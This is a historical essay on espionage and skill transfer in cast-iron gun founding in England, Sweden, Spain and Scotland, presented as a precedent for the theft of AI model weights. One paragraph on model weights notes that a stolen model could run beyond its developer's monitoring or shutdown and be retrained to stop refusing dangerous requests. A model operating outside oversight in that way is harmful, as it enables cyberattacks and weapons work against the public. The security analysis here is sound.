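# Industrial espionage on cannon and gun making as a precedent for the theft of AI model weights

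## What did a state need in order to make a reliable cannon?

From the sixteenth century to the nineteenth, European governments practised industrial espionage on one another's gun foundries. They bought cannon, smuggled out drawings and machinery, and hired away workmen, first from the iron founders of south-east England and later from British works such as the Carron Company in Scotland. The value of this espionage depended on how far a stolen design got a rival towards a working weapon, and people now ask the same question about AI models. For a cast-iron gun, the answer depends on how founders made one and how much of that work anyone could put on paper.

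### Why states wanted iron guns

In the early sixteenth century the best cannon were bronze, an alloy of copper and tin that contemporaries often called brass. Iron's main advantage was its price. *A Cast-Iron Cannon of the 1540s* (Awty, 1987) reports that the workmanship on a bronze gun, excluding the copper, cost 10 shillings a hundredweight in 1531, while complete English iron guns sold for the same amount (£10 a ton) in 1549 and still did in 1598. Iron also stood up better to rapid fire. *Cannon*, an article in the 1842 edition of Encyclopaedia Britannica, notes that bronze guns droop at the muzzle when fired quickly, and that British ships by then carried only iron guns.

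According to Ruffell (1995), in *The Gun*, a weak bronze gun usually bulged, whereas a weak iron gun burst, so gunners preferred bronze. Designers compensated by giving iron guns thicker walls. In the eighteenth-century proportions that the US National Park Service gives, the wall at the vent, the hole through which the gunner lit the charge, was one calibre thick in a bronze gun and about a seventh thicker in an iron gun. Extra metal was of little use if it had cavities in it. A state therefore accepted a gun only after proof, a test firing and inspection, and a reliable gun was one that passed proof and did not burst afterwards.

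### Ore, fuel and the choice of iron

Founders wrote down the quantities they used, which were easy to record. A Sussex founder whose accounts Blackman printed reckoned that each ton of iron took 4.3 loads of ore and nearly 3.4 loads of charcoal, including about 0.4 loads for drying the gun moulds. Ore and charcoal went into a blast furnace, a stack in which bellows force air through the burning charge until molten iron collects at the bottom. For a long time, founders cast guns directly from the molten iron.

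A rival with those figures could still have made bad iron. Blast-furnace metal changed often and suddenly, "from causes either unknown, or not under the command of the iron-master", as Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Boring* put it in 1823. The changes mattered because grey cast iron is tough and soft enough to bore, while white cast iron is brittle and so hard that workmen could neither bore the gun nor cut off its waste metal. Founders told the two apart by breaking a pig, a bar of iron from the furnace. A man lifted the pig above his head and threw it down across another. Grey iron was difficult to break and showed large crystalline grains; white iron broke easily and showed hardly any grain. Iron smelted with charcoal had a different-looking fracture from iron smelted with coke (coal first burnt to drive off its bitumen), so a founder who had learnt to judge one presumably had more to learn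 before he could judge the other.

The air furnace, also called a reverberatory furnace, gave founders more control over their iron. It remelted pigs, the bars of iron cast from a blast furnace. Coal burned on a grate, and a chimney thirty or forty feet high drew the flame across the pigs, so the metal never touched the fuel. Founders could choose their pigs, mix hard and soft grades, and expect the molten iron to keep roughly the same quality.

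A plan could show nearly everything about an air furnace's structure, including the openings, the height of the stack, and the nine-inch lining of fire-brick standing clear of the outer wall, but running the furnace took practice. The 1842 Encyclopaedia Britannica describes workmen heating a bed of sand until it turned glassy, which they checked with an iron rod. They then had to melt the pigs quickly, because iron that was heated too long before melting lost carbon and went from grey to white. The founder still needed judgement, but the air furnace moved most of it to choosing the pigs and pacing the melt, where he had some hope of exercising it well.

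### Pattern, mould and core

A drawing was most useful at the next step, making the pattern, a full-size model of the gun around which the moulder formed the mould. A turner could make one on a lathe, in wood, brass or pewter, from a sheet of dimensions. But metal shrinks as it cools, so the pattern has to be longer than the gun, and measuring a finished gun does not show by how much. The 1842 article gives six hundredths of an inch per foot for some kinds of cast iron, which is half of one per cent. Ruffell gives two and a half inches in a hundred for bronze, five times as much. The sand of the mould also shrank a little in drying, but the article gives no figure for that. Someone who measured a captured gun perfectly and turned a pattern to match would cast a gun slightly too short, though a trial or two would put that right.

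Founders had two ways of making the mould. The older method used loam, a clayey earth mixed with horse dung, cow's hair or chopped straw. Moulders built it up in layers over a model of straw rope and clay, drying each layer by fire, and then broke the model out, so every gun needed a new model. By 1842 British founders preferred dry sand, which they rammed around a reusable pattern inside an iron box bolted together in sections.

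The sand was harder to specify than the box, which anyone could draw. It had to be sharp-grained, with enough clay to hold an impression but not so much that it cracked in drying. To test the mixture, the moulder squeezed a handful and opened his fingers. If the lump kept its shape, the mixture was good. He then had to ram it hard and evenly, and leave it for about fifteen hours in a stove that was very hot, but not hot enough to turn the iron boxes red. Moisture left in the mould could be deadly. The Felbridge History Group's *Gunfounding* (2006) attributes a 1716 explosion at a foundry in Moorfields, London, which killed or wounded seventeen men, to a damp mould.

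If the founder used a core, he added it last. The core was a clay-covered iron rod, wound with wire, that he hung in the mould to leave a hole down the middle of the gun. Iron supports held it in place and stayed in the finished barrel. A drawing could show where the core belonged, but the founder still had to keep it there while several tons of liquid iron rose around it.

### Pouring and cooling

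Much of the craft of making a cannon was in the hours around the pour. According to the Felbridge History Group, judging when the metal was ready was among the decisions that took the most skill and experience, for both iron and bronze. Waiting also caused problems, because in the older practice the mould stood in a pit packed with earth and absorbed moisture the whole time. When the workmen opened the furnace, the iron ran down a sand gutter, which had to be just damp enough that the stream did not carry sand into the gun. One man skimmed off the slag as it passed.

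Some foundries also plunged a piece of green wood into the liquid metal at the top of the mould to prevent small cavities, which founders called honeycombs. The 1842 Encyclopaedia Britannica gives two possible explanations of why this helped, without choosing between them. Foundries evidently used methods that nobody could yet explain, so a spy who asked why they worked would have heard only guesses.

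That top portion of the casting was the head, a column of spare metal two or three feet long above the muzzle. It pressed down on the iron below, filled the gaps that opened as the gun shrank, and collected the dirt. Workmen cut it off afterwards. A drawing could help a good deal here by giving the length of the head, but the founder also needed enough metal to fill it. Awty describes a 1540s English iron saker, a medium-sized gun, that passed proof but has lost its muzzle. He suggests that the founder either made the head too small, leaving weak metal in the barrel, or ran short of iron, since the gun needed 1,400 or 1,500 pounds and local furnaces of the time held not much more than 1,120.

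The casting then cooled for ten or twelve hours before the men stripped off the mould. The way it cooled determined where flaws formed, which is why the core became a major issue.

### Casting solid and boring out

*Boring of Ordnance*, an entry in an early edition of Encyclopaedia Britannica, describes the fault in guns cast around a core. The iron hardened first where it touched the core and the mould. The metal in between hardened last and turned spongy as it contracted, which weakened the middle of the barrel wall, where density mattered most. Air from the core left further cavities, too deep for the cutters to remove. Ruffell notes that the core could also shift during the pour, leaving the hole crooked. The boring bar only widened this existing hole, so it tended to follow the crooked line.

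Solid casting dealt with these faults by leaving out the core. The founder poured a solid block and then drilled along its centre to make the bore. This removed the spongy metal in the centre, where the iron hardened last. Britain's Board of Ordnance, which bought guns for the forces, insisted on the method for iron guns from the 1770s. Musly, who wrote an artillery treatise in the 1760s, held that founders should cast bronze mortars hollow because the inner wall came out harder, but by 1842 the encyclopaedia treated the matter as closed.

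Casting guns solid moved part of the work from the casting pit to a machine. A hollow-cast gun needed only light reaming, up to about six millimetres, but a solid one needed its whole bore cut out. Horses could drive the mill for bronze guns, while large iron guns needed water or steam power. In the horizontal mill, the gun turned as a steel cutter on a fixed bar advanced into it. The bore ran true as long as the bar stayed still, which was an improvement over machines that turned the bar.

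Boring a cannon still required skill. The 1823 Encyclopaedia Britannica called for "an experienced workman" to centre the bar, and *Boring of Ordnance* gives the main difficulty as the contracted iron at the centre of the casting, which resisted the drill unevenly and pushed it off line. A stolen drawing of the mill would not have taught a workman to judge the bar's position by eye or to feel when the drill was starting to wander.

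The last stage was proof, the testing of finished guns. Brown (2001), in *Concealed plugs and rotten trunnions*, describes the British procedure at Woolwich around 1780: firings on two separate days with double the normal powder, an inspection of the bore with an instrument that checked its straightness and found flaws, and then water forced down the barrel to reveal cracks. This procedure is easy to write down, and a state that copied it would have known which of its guns were bad, though often not why. Even competent founders had guns fail. The Sussex founder in Blackman's accounts made 82 six-pounders for the Board in 1727 and had nine refused. Brown found that in 1780 and 1781 the share of guns that failed ran from under 5 per cent at the two largest suppliers to almost 85 per cent at the worst. These suppliers all faced the same Board and the same tests, so knowing what the customer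 wanted was a small part of being able to make it.

### The "knack" of a trade

The handful of sand, the broken pig and the moment to open the furnace are all examples of tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. The historian John R. Harris described it in a 1976 article, "Skills, Coal and British Industry in the Eighteenth Century". He argued that a craft combines a trained hand with judgement that needs both experience and intelligence, and that together they produce small pieces of expertise that are almost impossible to analyse. Harris called each of these a "knack" because the person who had it could hardly explain it to anybody else.

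Harris was thinking mainly of coal-burning industries such as glass and steel. Eugene Ferguson's obituary, *John R. Harris* (Technology and Culture, 1998), summarises Harris's finding that other countries had far more trouble acquiring coal-fuel techniques than machines, because the know-how belonged to nameless furnace workers and could leave Britain only with them. Gun founders who melted iron with coal faced much the same problem of managing heat, so the argument applies fairly well to them, though only by analogy.

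Some contemporaries thought so too. Epstein (2006), in *Transferring Technical Knowledge and Innovating in Europe, c.1200-c.1800*, takes as his motto a 1762 remark by the Frenchman Trudaine de Montigny that the crafts will never pass from one nation to another in writing, since only the eyes and habit can train men for such work. Epstein himself thinks that practically all technical knowledge before the nineteenth century had to travel "in the flesh". He points out that guild rules never specified what an apprentice should learn, and that guilds judged the training by its result, often a masterpiece. He also cites research showing that top-level expertise takes about ten years of focused practice in fields as different as chess and wine tasting.

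The importance of tacit knowledge can be overstated. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that in the eighteenth century, technical language and pictures captured more and more of what had once been tacit. Kate Smith disagrees in *The Potter's Skill*, a research proposal on eighteenth-century workmanship, arguing that people tried harder to write skills down but mostly failed to convey them. Mokyr accepts that texts probably supplemented personal contact rather than replacing it.

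The encyclopaedia articles partly support both sides. They describe the squeeze test for sand and the look of good iron, so some of what founders knew had gone unwritten only because nobody had needed to write it down. But a reader who knows that a squeezed lump of sand should hold its shape must still learn how firmly to squeeze, and he would learn that by spoiling moulds.

### What a thief could take

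Four different things were open to theft, and they did not contain the same knowledge.

The new owner of a finished gun could fire it at once, measure it, or break it up to examine the metal. But he could not learn from it the shrinkage allowance, the moulding sand, or the mixture of pig iron used to make it. He also could not see the casting head or the square lug by which the boring mill gripped the casting, because the workmen had already cut them off.

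Here, "design" means anything people can write, draw or model about a gun or its manufacture. A design could be very detailed. Gaspard Monge's manual on cannon-making, which the French revolutionary government had printed and sent to ironmasters and founders across France in 1794, illustrated five kinds of boring machine and the instruments used to test guns. A design was easy to copy and gave every dimension, but it conveyed hardly any of the judgement needed to make a gun.

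A machine such as a boring mill reduced the skill required of a workman, because its frame and bearings kept the cut straight. It still needed power, sharp cutters and somebody to set it up.

A state that hired a skilled worker gained his tacit knowledge, and he could train others. But foundry work was divided among specialists. Loam moulders, for instance, were a separate class from ordinary sand moulders, so a state that hired one man might get only one step of the process.

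Whichever of these a state obtained, it also needed complementary resources, meaning everything else required to make cannon: ore that would yield grey iron, suitable fuel, water or steam power, and money to keep a foundry running while its first guns failed.

### Model weights

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model performs well, and the developer then stores them as files, without which nobody can run the model. Training a leading model requires enormous spending on chips, electricity and staff, whereas copying the files requires only access to them and somewhere to store them. People who fear such a theft mostly have foreign states and criminal groups in mind. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power could run the model where the developer could neither monitor it nor switch it off, retrain it to stop refusing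 dangerous requests, and use it for cyberattacks or weapons research.

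## How did England gain its lead in cast-iron guns, and how did rivals catch up?

English founders learnt much of their trade from foreigners before other states bought, smuggled and tried to copy their guns. Early in his reign, Henry VIII bought most of his bronze guns from Flanders. They were expensive, and the supply depended on the goodwill of Flanders' Habsburg rulers, so he hired founders to work in London. According to Awty, they included the Frenchman Peter Baude, two English brothers called Owen, and the Arcana family from Cesena in Italy.

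### From Jülich to Buxted

The Weald, a wooded region across Sussex, Kent and Surrey, already had blast furnaces and had produced iron cannon. In the first decade of the century, founders at Newbridge in Ashdown Forest cast them in two pieces, a barrel and a separate chamber for the powder. If the chamber screwed into the barrel, it swelled in the heat of firing, and gunners couldn't unscrew it to reload until it cooled. If it was held in place by a loose wedge, the shot lost force or the gun endangered its crew. A one-piece gun that loaded from the muzzle avoided these problems, but the only satisfactory ones then were bronze.

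The Elizabethan chronicler Holinshed dated England's first one-piece iron guns to 1543, at Buxted in Sussex, where the parson, William Levett, ran an ironworks. Holinshed credited Baude with helping Levett. Awty presumes that Baude showed the ironfounders how to adapt bronze-gun patterns to make moulds for iron guns.

Holinshed's date of 1543 may be slightly too early. A second chronicler, John Stow, placed Baude's iron guns after the king's return from Boulogne at the end of September 1544, and the earliest surviving order for Levett's guns dates from July 1545. Awty concludes that Buxted was producing very little in the autumn of 1544 and was in full production by the following July. In December 1546 Levett received £200 towards making 120 guns. If Holinshed was right about 1543, a working furnace took about two years to reach a steady output, even with one of the king's own gunfounders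 on hand.

Baude was probably not the only foreign source. Awty and Whittick (2002), in *The lordship of Canterbury, iron-founding at Buxted*, report that founders in the duchy of Jülich, in the Rhineland, cast iron guns upright in pits lined with wooden staves in 1539 and 1540. They suggest that the technique travelled to Normandy in 1540 and to the Weald in 1543, because Francis I of France and Henry VIII had both allied themselves with William de La Marck, Duke of Cleves. This suggestion rests only on a match of dates and alliances, but other evidence also points to a foreign source. An inventory of February 1547 lists eleven cast-iron sakers at Portsmouth, nine made by Levett and two "of Flanders making", so somebody across the Channel was producing such guns almost as early as Buxted was.

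Awty and Whittick trace Levett's furnace at Buxted to about 1490, when John Morton, the Archbishop of Canterbury, probably had it built. But the method of making guns there was new, and England seems to have imported it.

Awty cites two explanations for the Wealden guns' success at this time. Carlo Cipolla credited the local ore, which was rich in phosphorus and, he believed, made tough iron. Rhys Jenkins credited new moulding techniques and a better shape. The Wealden guns were long and narrow like bronze ones, whereas earlier cast-iron guns in Germany, France and Italy had been short and wide. Rivals who saw a Wealden gun could copy its shape but not its ore. Sweden later succeeded with its own ore, which suggests that the Wealden ore was at most an advantage, not a necessity.

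### Licences and bonds

Cheap iron guns mattered most at sea. Alcalá-Zamora y Queipo de Llano (1974), in *Historia de una empresa siderúrgica española*, argues that from the later sixteenth century naval power depended more on how many guns a state had than on how good they were. A warship carried more and larger guns than an army. A country that could not obtain several thousand guns had to give up the ocean and its trade, and few states could afford that many in bronze.

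English ministers saw the danger of the guns reaching hostile buyers, and they came to fear Spain most. In early 1574 Christopher Baker, an Admiralty employee, complained that the ironworks were using up timber the navy needed for ships, and that vessels armed with Wealden guns were endangering English merchants. Ralph Hogge, the queen's gunstonemaker (her supplier of iron shot), also warned about uncontrolled exports. He held the exclusive licence to export guns, so he had a commercial as well as a patriotic reason for alarm.

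The Privy Council, the queen's inner body of ministers, acted quickly. According to *The 1574 Lists of Ironworks in the Weald* (Teesdale, 1986), a messenger named Robert Pedley toured the district between 17 February and 11 March and warned 56 owners and tenants to come to court and sign bonds for £2,000 each. They would forfeit the money if they cast or sold guns without a special licence. Forty-four of the bonds survive. At the going price of £10 a ton, £2,000 would have bought two hundred tons of guns. The Council demanded this sum even from men who ran only a forge, which was used to hammer iron and could not cast cannon.

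The Council was less strict with people of rank. It excused thirteen of those on Pedley's list, including two peers, three knights and, oddly, four gunfounders. Five of the thirteen eventually signed anyway, among them the financier Sir Thomas Gresham, who did so to get a licence to send a hundred culverins (long, fairly heavy guns) to Denmark. The government wanted to choose the customers and did not intend to end the trade.

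Rules from about 1587, the year before the Spanish Armada, tried to stop merchants from declaring a voyage to another English port and then taking guns abroad. In the text published as the University of Bristol's *That no Ordnance should be Exported except through certain Named Ports* (2005), guns could leave only from Rochester, Meeching (now Newhaven), Hull, Bristol and the Tower wharf in London. Before loading, the merchant had to name his destination and give a bond for twice the value of the guns. On arrival he had to obtain a certificate of delivery under the town's seal, signed by the mayor and the customs officers, and carry it back. The shipowner gave a separate bond for twice the value of his freight. The final buyer had to promise that the guns were for his own use and that he could produce them at any time. Officials who sealed a false certificate risked prison, which suggests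 that some had been taking bribes or failing to check.

The government also continued to place the founders themselves under bond. A list from November 1590, published by the Kent Archaeological Society, records gunfounders bound for £1,000 each, with guarantors liable for £100 apiece. One of these founders was Thomas Browne of Chiddingstone. Six or perhaps seven Wealden furnaces could supply guns in 1594, according to *‘England's Vulcan’* (2008), a history of artillery supply under the early Stuarts. Over the next generation, Browne and his son John took over most of that business.

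### Aynscombe and the Spanish ambassador

The smuggling case with the largest consequences may have been a legal export. Late in 1620 the government heard that iron guns were leaving through Lewes, in Sussex, for the Spanish ambassador, the Count of Gondomar. He had a licence for a hundred guns, which a captain named Lucas Weston was to carry in the *Pearl* to Portugal, then under the Spanish crown. Stephen Aynscombe, who ran Pounsley Furnace, supplied the guns. However, *Browne, Gunfounder to the Stuarts* (Ruth Brown, 2005) says that the licence was a forgery and Aynscombe was the culprit.

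On 22 November a committee began to investigate how the privy seal had turned up in Lewes when it should have stayed with the Treasury commissioners as their warrant. The Privy Council sent the sheriff of Sussex to seize guns lying behind houses, beside the river and in a warehouse. It also told him to put out the fire at Pounsley and make sure nobody relit it. Officers counted 79 guns in all. By then, the Council believed, Aynscombe had fled abroad.

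Tim Cornish, in the Wealden Iron Research Group's bulletin for 2006, thinks the accusation was false, though he concedes that Aynscombe had a record as a gun smuggler. He argues that the charge arose from Londoners' hatred of Gondomar, who was then promoting a marriage between Prince Charles and a Spanish princess. The ambassador was so close to James I that he hardly needed a forged licence, and the story of the stolen seal seems to Cornish a desperate attempt to explain why Aynscombe's papers were in order. James pardoned Aynscombe in July 1621, and by 1622 Aynscombe had recovered his goods and sold them at Tower Hill, the London gun market.

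The pardon proves little, because the king wanted a Spanish marriage and so had reason to pardon even a guilty man. The return of the goods fits Cornish's version rather better. Either way, a single document could have allowed a hundred guns to go to Spain, and the officials responsible for checking it could not tell whether it was valid.

### What a smuggled gun gave its buyer

If the *Pearl* had sailed with a full cargo, Spain would have gained a hundred guns that it could mount and fire immediately, but having them would not have enabled it to make more, because a finished gun revealed little about how it was made.

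Spain owned and fired foreign guns for decades without learning to make them. Alcalá-Zamora writes that under Philip II and Philip III, Spain obtained its most essential guns in small numbers through secret diplomacy and fraudulent trade, and that Gondomar was one of several officials who knew this business well. Meanwhile, Spanish attempts to cast iron guns at home, which began in the last third of the sixteenth century, failed.

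Lack of skill was one of several obstacles. Alcalá-Zamora writes that a foundry needed ore, fuel, water, money, energetic entrepreneurs and a way to settle disputes with local industries that wanted the same wood. Once running, it also needed steady military orders, because civilians seldom wanted such large castings, and many works across Europe soon closed. But he emphasizes the shortage of expert workmen, who had to rely on intuition or practice to solve chemical problems that science could not yet explain.

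### Hunting for workmen and hiding a design

Some foreigners tried to recruit the workmen. In June 1627 officials in Kent arrested a Frenchman, Michel Donnevide, on suspicion of trying to lure away John Browne's founders and take them secretly overseas. The Privy Council feared that he would carry the art "into forrain countries where it is not yett knowne". It ordered Browne to watch his men, to have any who left brought back, and to hold them until they gave security that they would stay in the kingdom.

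Browne had already made a similar complaint about a rival at home. James I had granted Nathaniel Edwards and James Galloway a patent to cast iron guns in Scotland, and they hired some of Browne's men. Browne had the men stopped on the road, claiming that Edwards meant to take them abroad. To get them back, he had to promise enough work that they would have no reason to leave. The Council drew up a list naming more than twenty founders and fillers, several with their sons, which suggests that few people had the skill and that fathers passed it to their sons.

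These episodes show that both sides thought the workmen mattered most, but their importance is easy to overstate. Browne had a strong motive to describe a competitor's hiring as a threat to the realm. Ruth Brown records Donnevide's arrest and the warnings that followed it, but does not record any founder who reached a foreign works by this route.

The crown also tried to keep a gun design to itself, with even less success. By March 1626 John Browne had cast six unusually light iron guns, of a kind called drakes, using a specially refined metal and a narrower, tapered powder chamber that took a smaller charge. The navy was pleased, and Charles I began restricting their sale. In March 1630 he forbade Browne to cast or sell any more, apart from 24 for a colony on the American coast, and asked for an account of every iron drake Browne had made. By December the king had allowed sales to his own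 subjects, because drakes had become common in other countries and English merchants were at a disadvantage without them.

This is hardly surprising, since the chambered light gun was a Spanish invention that the Dutch had copied in the 1610s. Browne's own contribution was the metal, and nobody today knows how he refined it. The gun's design spread across at least two borders within a few decades, but his refining method seems to have been lost when his business ended.

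### Sweden

England's most damaging rival grew out of England's own export trade. In 1619 Browne told officials that he employed 200 men and that the Dutch had bought more than half of his guns, under licence. His family's main customer was Elias Trip, the leading Dutch arms dealer. But the licences were becoming unreliable. In 1617 James allowed 200 guns to go to the Netherlands and announced that no more would follow for some time, and in 1618 the government refused both the Dutch navies and Venice.

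The Aynscombe affair made things worse. A commission decided that only two furnaces should cast guns, and the right to supply merchants went to Sackville Crowe, a minor official with a friend at court. Browne protested that the king's orders kept him busy for only ten days a year. He added that nobody could cast large guns such as culverins without first casting many smaller ones, which only merchants bought. Browne was protecting his income, but his argument is plausible because a founder who learns by practice also needs to keep practising. At the time there were four gun furnaces in Sussex and one in Wales. Within a few years the Welsh furnace had closed, and only the works under Browne and Crowe were left in the Weald.

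Dutch merchants who could no longer count on English guns invested in Sweden. Cast-iron gun foundries had already begun to displace older methods there after 1580, according to the website Weapons and Warfare, and Finspångs kommun's *History of Finspång* describes a royal ironworks that made cannon in the sixteenth century. Sweden lacked capital and enough skilled people, and Louis De Geer, a rich merchant and Trip's brother-in-law, supplied both. *Iron and Steel in Sweden* gives 1626 and 1627 as the start of a new era at the crown works he took over. At Finspång he built blast furnaces and gun foundries and improved the forges on the Walloon pattern, according to the historical handbook *Sweden*.

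The Walloons were the French-speaking people of the southern Netherlands and the country around Liège. *Reign of Gustavus Adolphus, 1611–1632* credits De Geer with persuading skilled miners and ironworkers to emigrate from what is now Belgium. Many were charcoal burners and hammersmiths, so he brought over much of an iron industry, not only its gunfounders. None of these accounts mentions English workmen or English drawings. Liège is not far from Jülich, so if Awty and Whittick are right about where the Wealden method came from, De Geer was recruiting close to its source and would have had little need to steal it from the Weald.

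By April 1631, Browne was complaining of the "great esteem" in which buyers held Swedish guns. This was four or five years after De Geer took over the crown works and about fifty years after Sweden's first cast-iron foundries opened. The shorter period measures how fast money and imported workmen could expand an existing industry, not how long it took to learn gunfounding from scratch.

### Spain and Russia

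Jean Curtius, an arms merchant from Liège, set up Spain's first lasting foundry for iron guns in 1622 at Liérganes, near Santander. According to Navarro-Satrustegui (2026), in *Skill Acquisition and Career Progression in the Preindustrial Iron Industry*, the promoters first wanted a site in the Basque Country. Local opposition stopped this plan because the region's many small ironworks, an older type that made wrought iron, needed the same timber. Liérganes had plenty of wood, water power from the river Miera, and ore from nearby and, by sea, from Somorrostro.

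Nobody in the district had ever run a blast furnace, so the company had to bring in skilled workers from abroad. Alcalá-Zamora attributes Spain's success to its rule over Flanders, and locals called the newcomers Flemings. Relations were poor. Bartolomé Marcos, who has studied the colony, found a record of a bloody fight in September 1631 between a villager and a workman named Juan de Matías, when the foreigners can hardly have spoken Castilian. Disputes went on until 1794, but the families stayed, and Alcalá-Zamora met some of their descendants at La Cavada, the neighbouring works, while writing his book.

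Spain took about half a century to get from its first failed attempts to a foundry that lasted. Even afterwards, the skill hardly spread beyond the factory. Navarro-Satrustegui identified 68 men in the payrolls from 1764 to 1800 who became loaders, the workers who fed ore and charcoal into the furnace. All but six had come from other jobs in the same works, because there was nowhere else in the region to learn. One advantage for the crown was that the factory could replace its experts from within and no longer depended on recruits from the Low Countries.

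Russia started later still. In 1632 the Dutch merchant Andries Winius obtained the tsar's permission to build ironworks near Tula, south of Moscow, and he too relied on founders from western Europe. Weapons and Warfare describes both Russia and Sweden as latecomers with ample ore and forest, but argues that only Sweden took full advantage of them in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Winius was a foreigner working under a concession, much like Curtius in Spain. The tsar did not need English founders or an English secret to get the ironworks.

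### How long the lead lasted

Awty says England dominated the western European market for "almost a century". The period from July 1545, when Buxted was in full production, to April 1631, when Browne told the government that he could no longer sell at his old prices, is 86 years. During that time, England could make dependable iron guns in quantity at a price that others could not match. It never had a monopoly of the knowledge, since founders in Jülich were casting iron guns before Buxted was, and Sweden was casting them by the 1580s.

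The price also fell. Browne reported in 1631 that guns which had sold for 15 guilders now fetched 8, and he blamed Trip's promotion of Swedish guns. In 1633 he petitioned again about Swedish underselling and told the king that iron guns were "first found out in this kingdom", which was probably untrue. By about 1634 he could not fulfil a contract he had paid £18,000 for, to export 6,000 tons. Soon afterwards he asked for three years' protection from his creditors, having pledged himself and his friends for £26,000.

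Browne was asking for relief each time, so he had an interest in blaming foreigners. His own government caused part of the damage. In 1629 Charles I had decided to sell 4,000 tons of iron guns to the Dutch, partly to redeem crown jewels he had pawned in Amsterdam, and Browne was under contract to supply many of the guns. Perhaps only some of them ever crossed the North Sea, but a sale that large must have pushed prices down even without Swedish competition.

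Even so, the case for Swedish production as the main cause is much stronger than the case for theft, which rests on one arrested Frenchman and the suspicions of a founder who was losing money. Sweden had the customers, the capital and Walloon workmen, and Browne also complained that its merchants enjoyed generous privileges from the state. Ruth Brown finds that Swedish guns won buyers by quality as well as low price, and that France and the Netherlands particularly welcomed them because they did not want to depend on England. The controls meant to keep English guns out of enemy hands had given friendly buyers a reason to buy from a competitor.

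## Could British founders copy one another?

Foreign founders faced export controls, a new language and often unfamiliar ore, so their record does not show how hard the craft itself was. British newcomers had fewer of these problems. They could hire experienced men openly and sold to the same Board of Ordnance as the established founders, but some of them still made very bad guns.

### Carron hires its teachers

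The Carron Company opened its ironworks near Falkirk in 1759, when Scotland had hardly any large-scale industry. According to Bailey's *The Export of Industrial Technology to Eastern Europe from Carron*, two of the founding partners, John Roebuck and Samuel Garbett, searched England for skilled men and offered them high pay to come north. They took William Downing, a millwright and bellows maker, from a foundry in the Midlands. Furnacemen, and then overseers for the moulding and casting floors, came from around Coalbrookdale in Shropshire, which led the world in smelting with coke. The company promised Robert Hawkins £100, as much as it paid the manager of the works, to teach Scotsmen to bore cylinders for steam engines. Some of that skill presumably carried over to guns.

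Carron meant to keep its teachers only briefly. It told Downing and a colleague to bring only two workmen because it planned to train Scots. Garbett hoped that once the Englishmen had built one furnace, the company could build the next without them. Carron also sent men back to English foundries to inspect the machinery and copy it.

None of the partners had ever made a gun. Falkirk Local History Society's *Carron Guns* describes how the resident manager, William Cadell junior, visited Edinburgh Castle in October 1761, supposedly to take measurements and patterns from the guns there. In November the company cast its first gun, a six-pounder, but it took far longer to make guns that the Board would accept.

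David Butler follows the next twelve years in an article from the Wealden Iron Research Group (2019). Carron hired at least two teams of moulders from Sussex in about 1761, but it was still short of skilled men and turned out so many bad guns that it stopped making them late in 1762. It started again in 1764 with a gunfounder from Hampshire, and that year it won a contract from the Board. Butler gives these results from proof:

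| Date of proof | Carron guns tested | Failed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1765 | 24 | 8 | 33% |
| August 1765 | 86 | 32 | 37% |
| December 1765 | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| April 1766 | 63 | 10 | 16% |
| May 1767 | 100 | 63 | 63% |
| May 1773 | 133 | 36 | 27% |

Carron did not improve steadily with practice. It seemed to be getting better until the spring of 1766, but a year later nearly two-thirds of its guns failed. Staffing probably explains some of this. In May 1765 some of the Sussex men left unexpectedly because somebody had enticed them back south, and in 1767 the company was short of moulders and borers. It wanted Sussex men but could not persuade any skilled borers to come. The Board's order of 1766 also included guns as large as 32-pounders, which may have been harder to cast.

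The Board kept buying from Carron anyway, and in 1769 gave it the largest order of the year, for 497 guns. In mid-1770 the navy complained that guns were bursting during training, and almost all of them were Carron's. By February 1773 the company was blaming an employee who, it said, had lost his senses.

Two Carron twelve-pounders burst during proof testing that May. The Board asked John and Peter Verbruggen, the Dutch founders who ran its brass foundry at Woolwich, to examine the metal, and they found it badly refined. The Board then rejected every gun that Carron had submitted that month. Brown adds that the Board and the Admiralty began to remove and destroy the Carron guns already in service.

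Rose Fuller, whose family cast guns at Heathfield in Sussex, heard at Woolwich that the Board had run a more direct test, comparing five guns from five Sussex foundries with five from Carron. Every Carron gun reportedly burst before its tenth shot, while each Sussex gun survived 45. Fuller was repeating gossip from the gun wharf, and he badly wanted the trade back. But Butler thinks his information could well be correct, because the Board did order special tests in November 1772 and June 1773. If so, five separate Sussex works could make guns that survived 45 shots, and Carron still could not, even with Sussex moulders.

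### The Board changes the method

Fuller expected the Board never to buy guns made with coke again. But in July 1773 it ordered three trial eighteen-pounders from Anthony Bacon, a merchant and member of Parliament with ironworks at Merthyr Tydfil in South Wales. The trial compared charcoal iron, coke iron and a mixture of the two. Bacon also delivered a fourth gun, cast solid and then bored, which interested the Board most.

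Bacon was probably acting for John Wilkinson, a Shropshire ironmaster, according to the conference abstract *British Gunfounding after the Weald*, which dates their proposal to 1774. Wilkinson patented the method in January of that year.

The Verbruggens reported that solid castings had more compact metal than guns cast around a core, though they could not say how much more solid casting would cost. Bacon estimated £20 a ton. In August 1776 the Board said it would accept only guns bored from the solid, and it gave him a contract for 300 tons at £18 a ton.

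The new rule largely ended cannon founding in the Weald, since its ironmasters were apparently unwilling to pay for the boring mills. Butler thinks they could not have competed anyway with the Wilkinsons, who remelted coke iron in air furnaces fired with cheap raw coal and could also melt down broken cannon. The American war had begun in 1775, so the Board was excluding its most experienced suppliers when it needed many guns.

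Wilkinson's patent threatened to stop other founders from using his method of boring guns. *Revocation of Wilkinson's Patent* (2017), a summary of the Privy Council papers, records a complaint from the Ordnance Office in February 1775 that he had sent warnings to its contractors. The Board of Ordnance's argument, printed in The London Gazette in June 1779, was that the Verbruggens were already using the method at Woolwich before the patent, and that the government had paid to bring them over to use it on brass guns. This overstated the Board's case, because boring brass guns does not show that anyone could do the same with iron. The law officers invited Wilkinson to prove his right by suing one of the contractors, but he declined. On 16 June the king voided the patent, which left any founder in the kingdom free to try the method.

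Carron had already copied Wilkinson's boring machine. Its technical adviser, the engineer John Smeaton, apparently showed the company how the machine worked, and Carron was making solid-cast guns by 1776. Wilkinson's patent probably did not bind a Scottish firm, because its terms mention only England, Wales and Berwick. Smeaton had designed an earlier boring mill for Carron after the company called him in in 1771, but it had not fixed the faults in its guns. This time Carron was also working on its iron. It built a new assay furnace in 1774, and *The Carronade* (Bailey, 2019) describes the company blending local ores with ore from Cumbria and recording the results.

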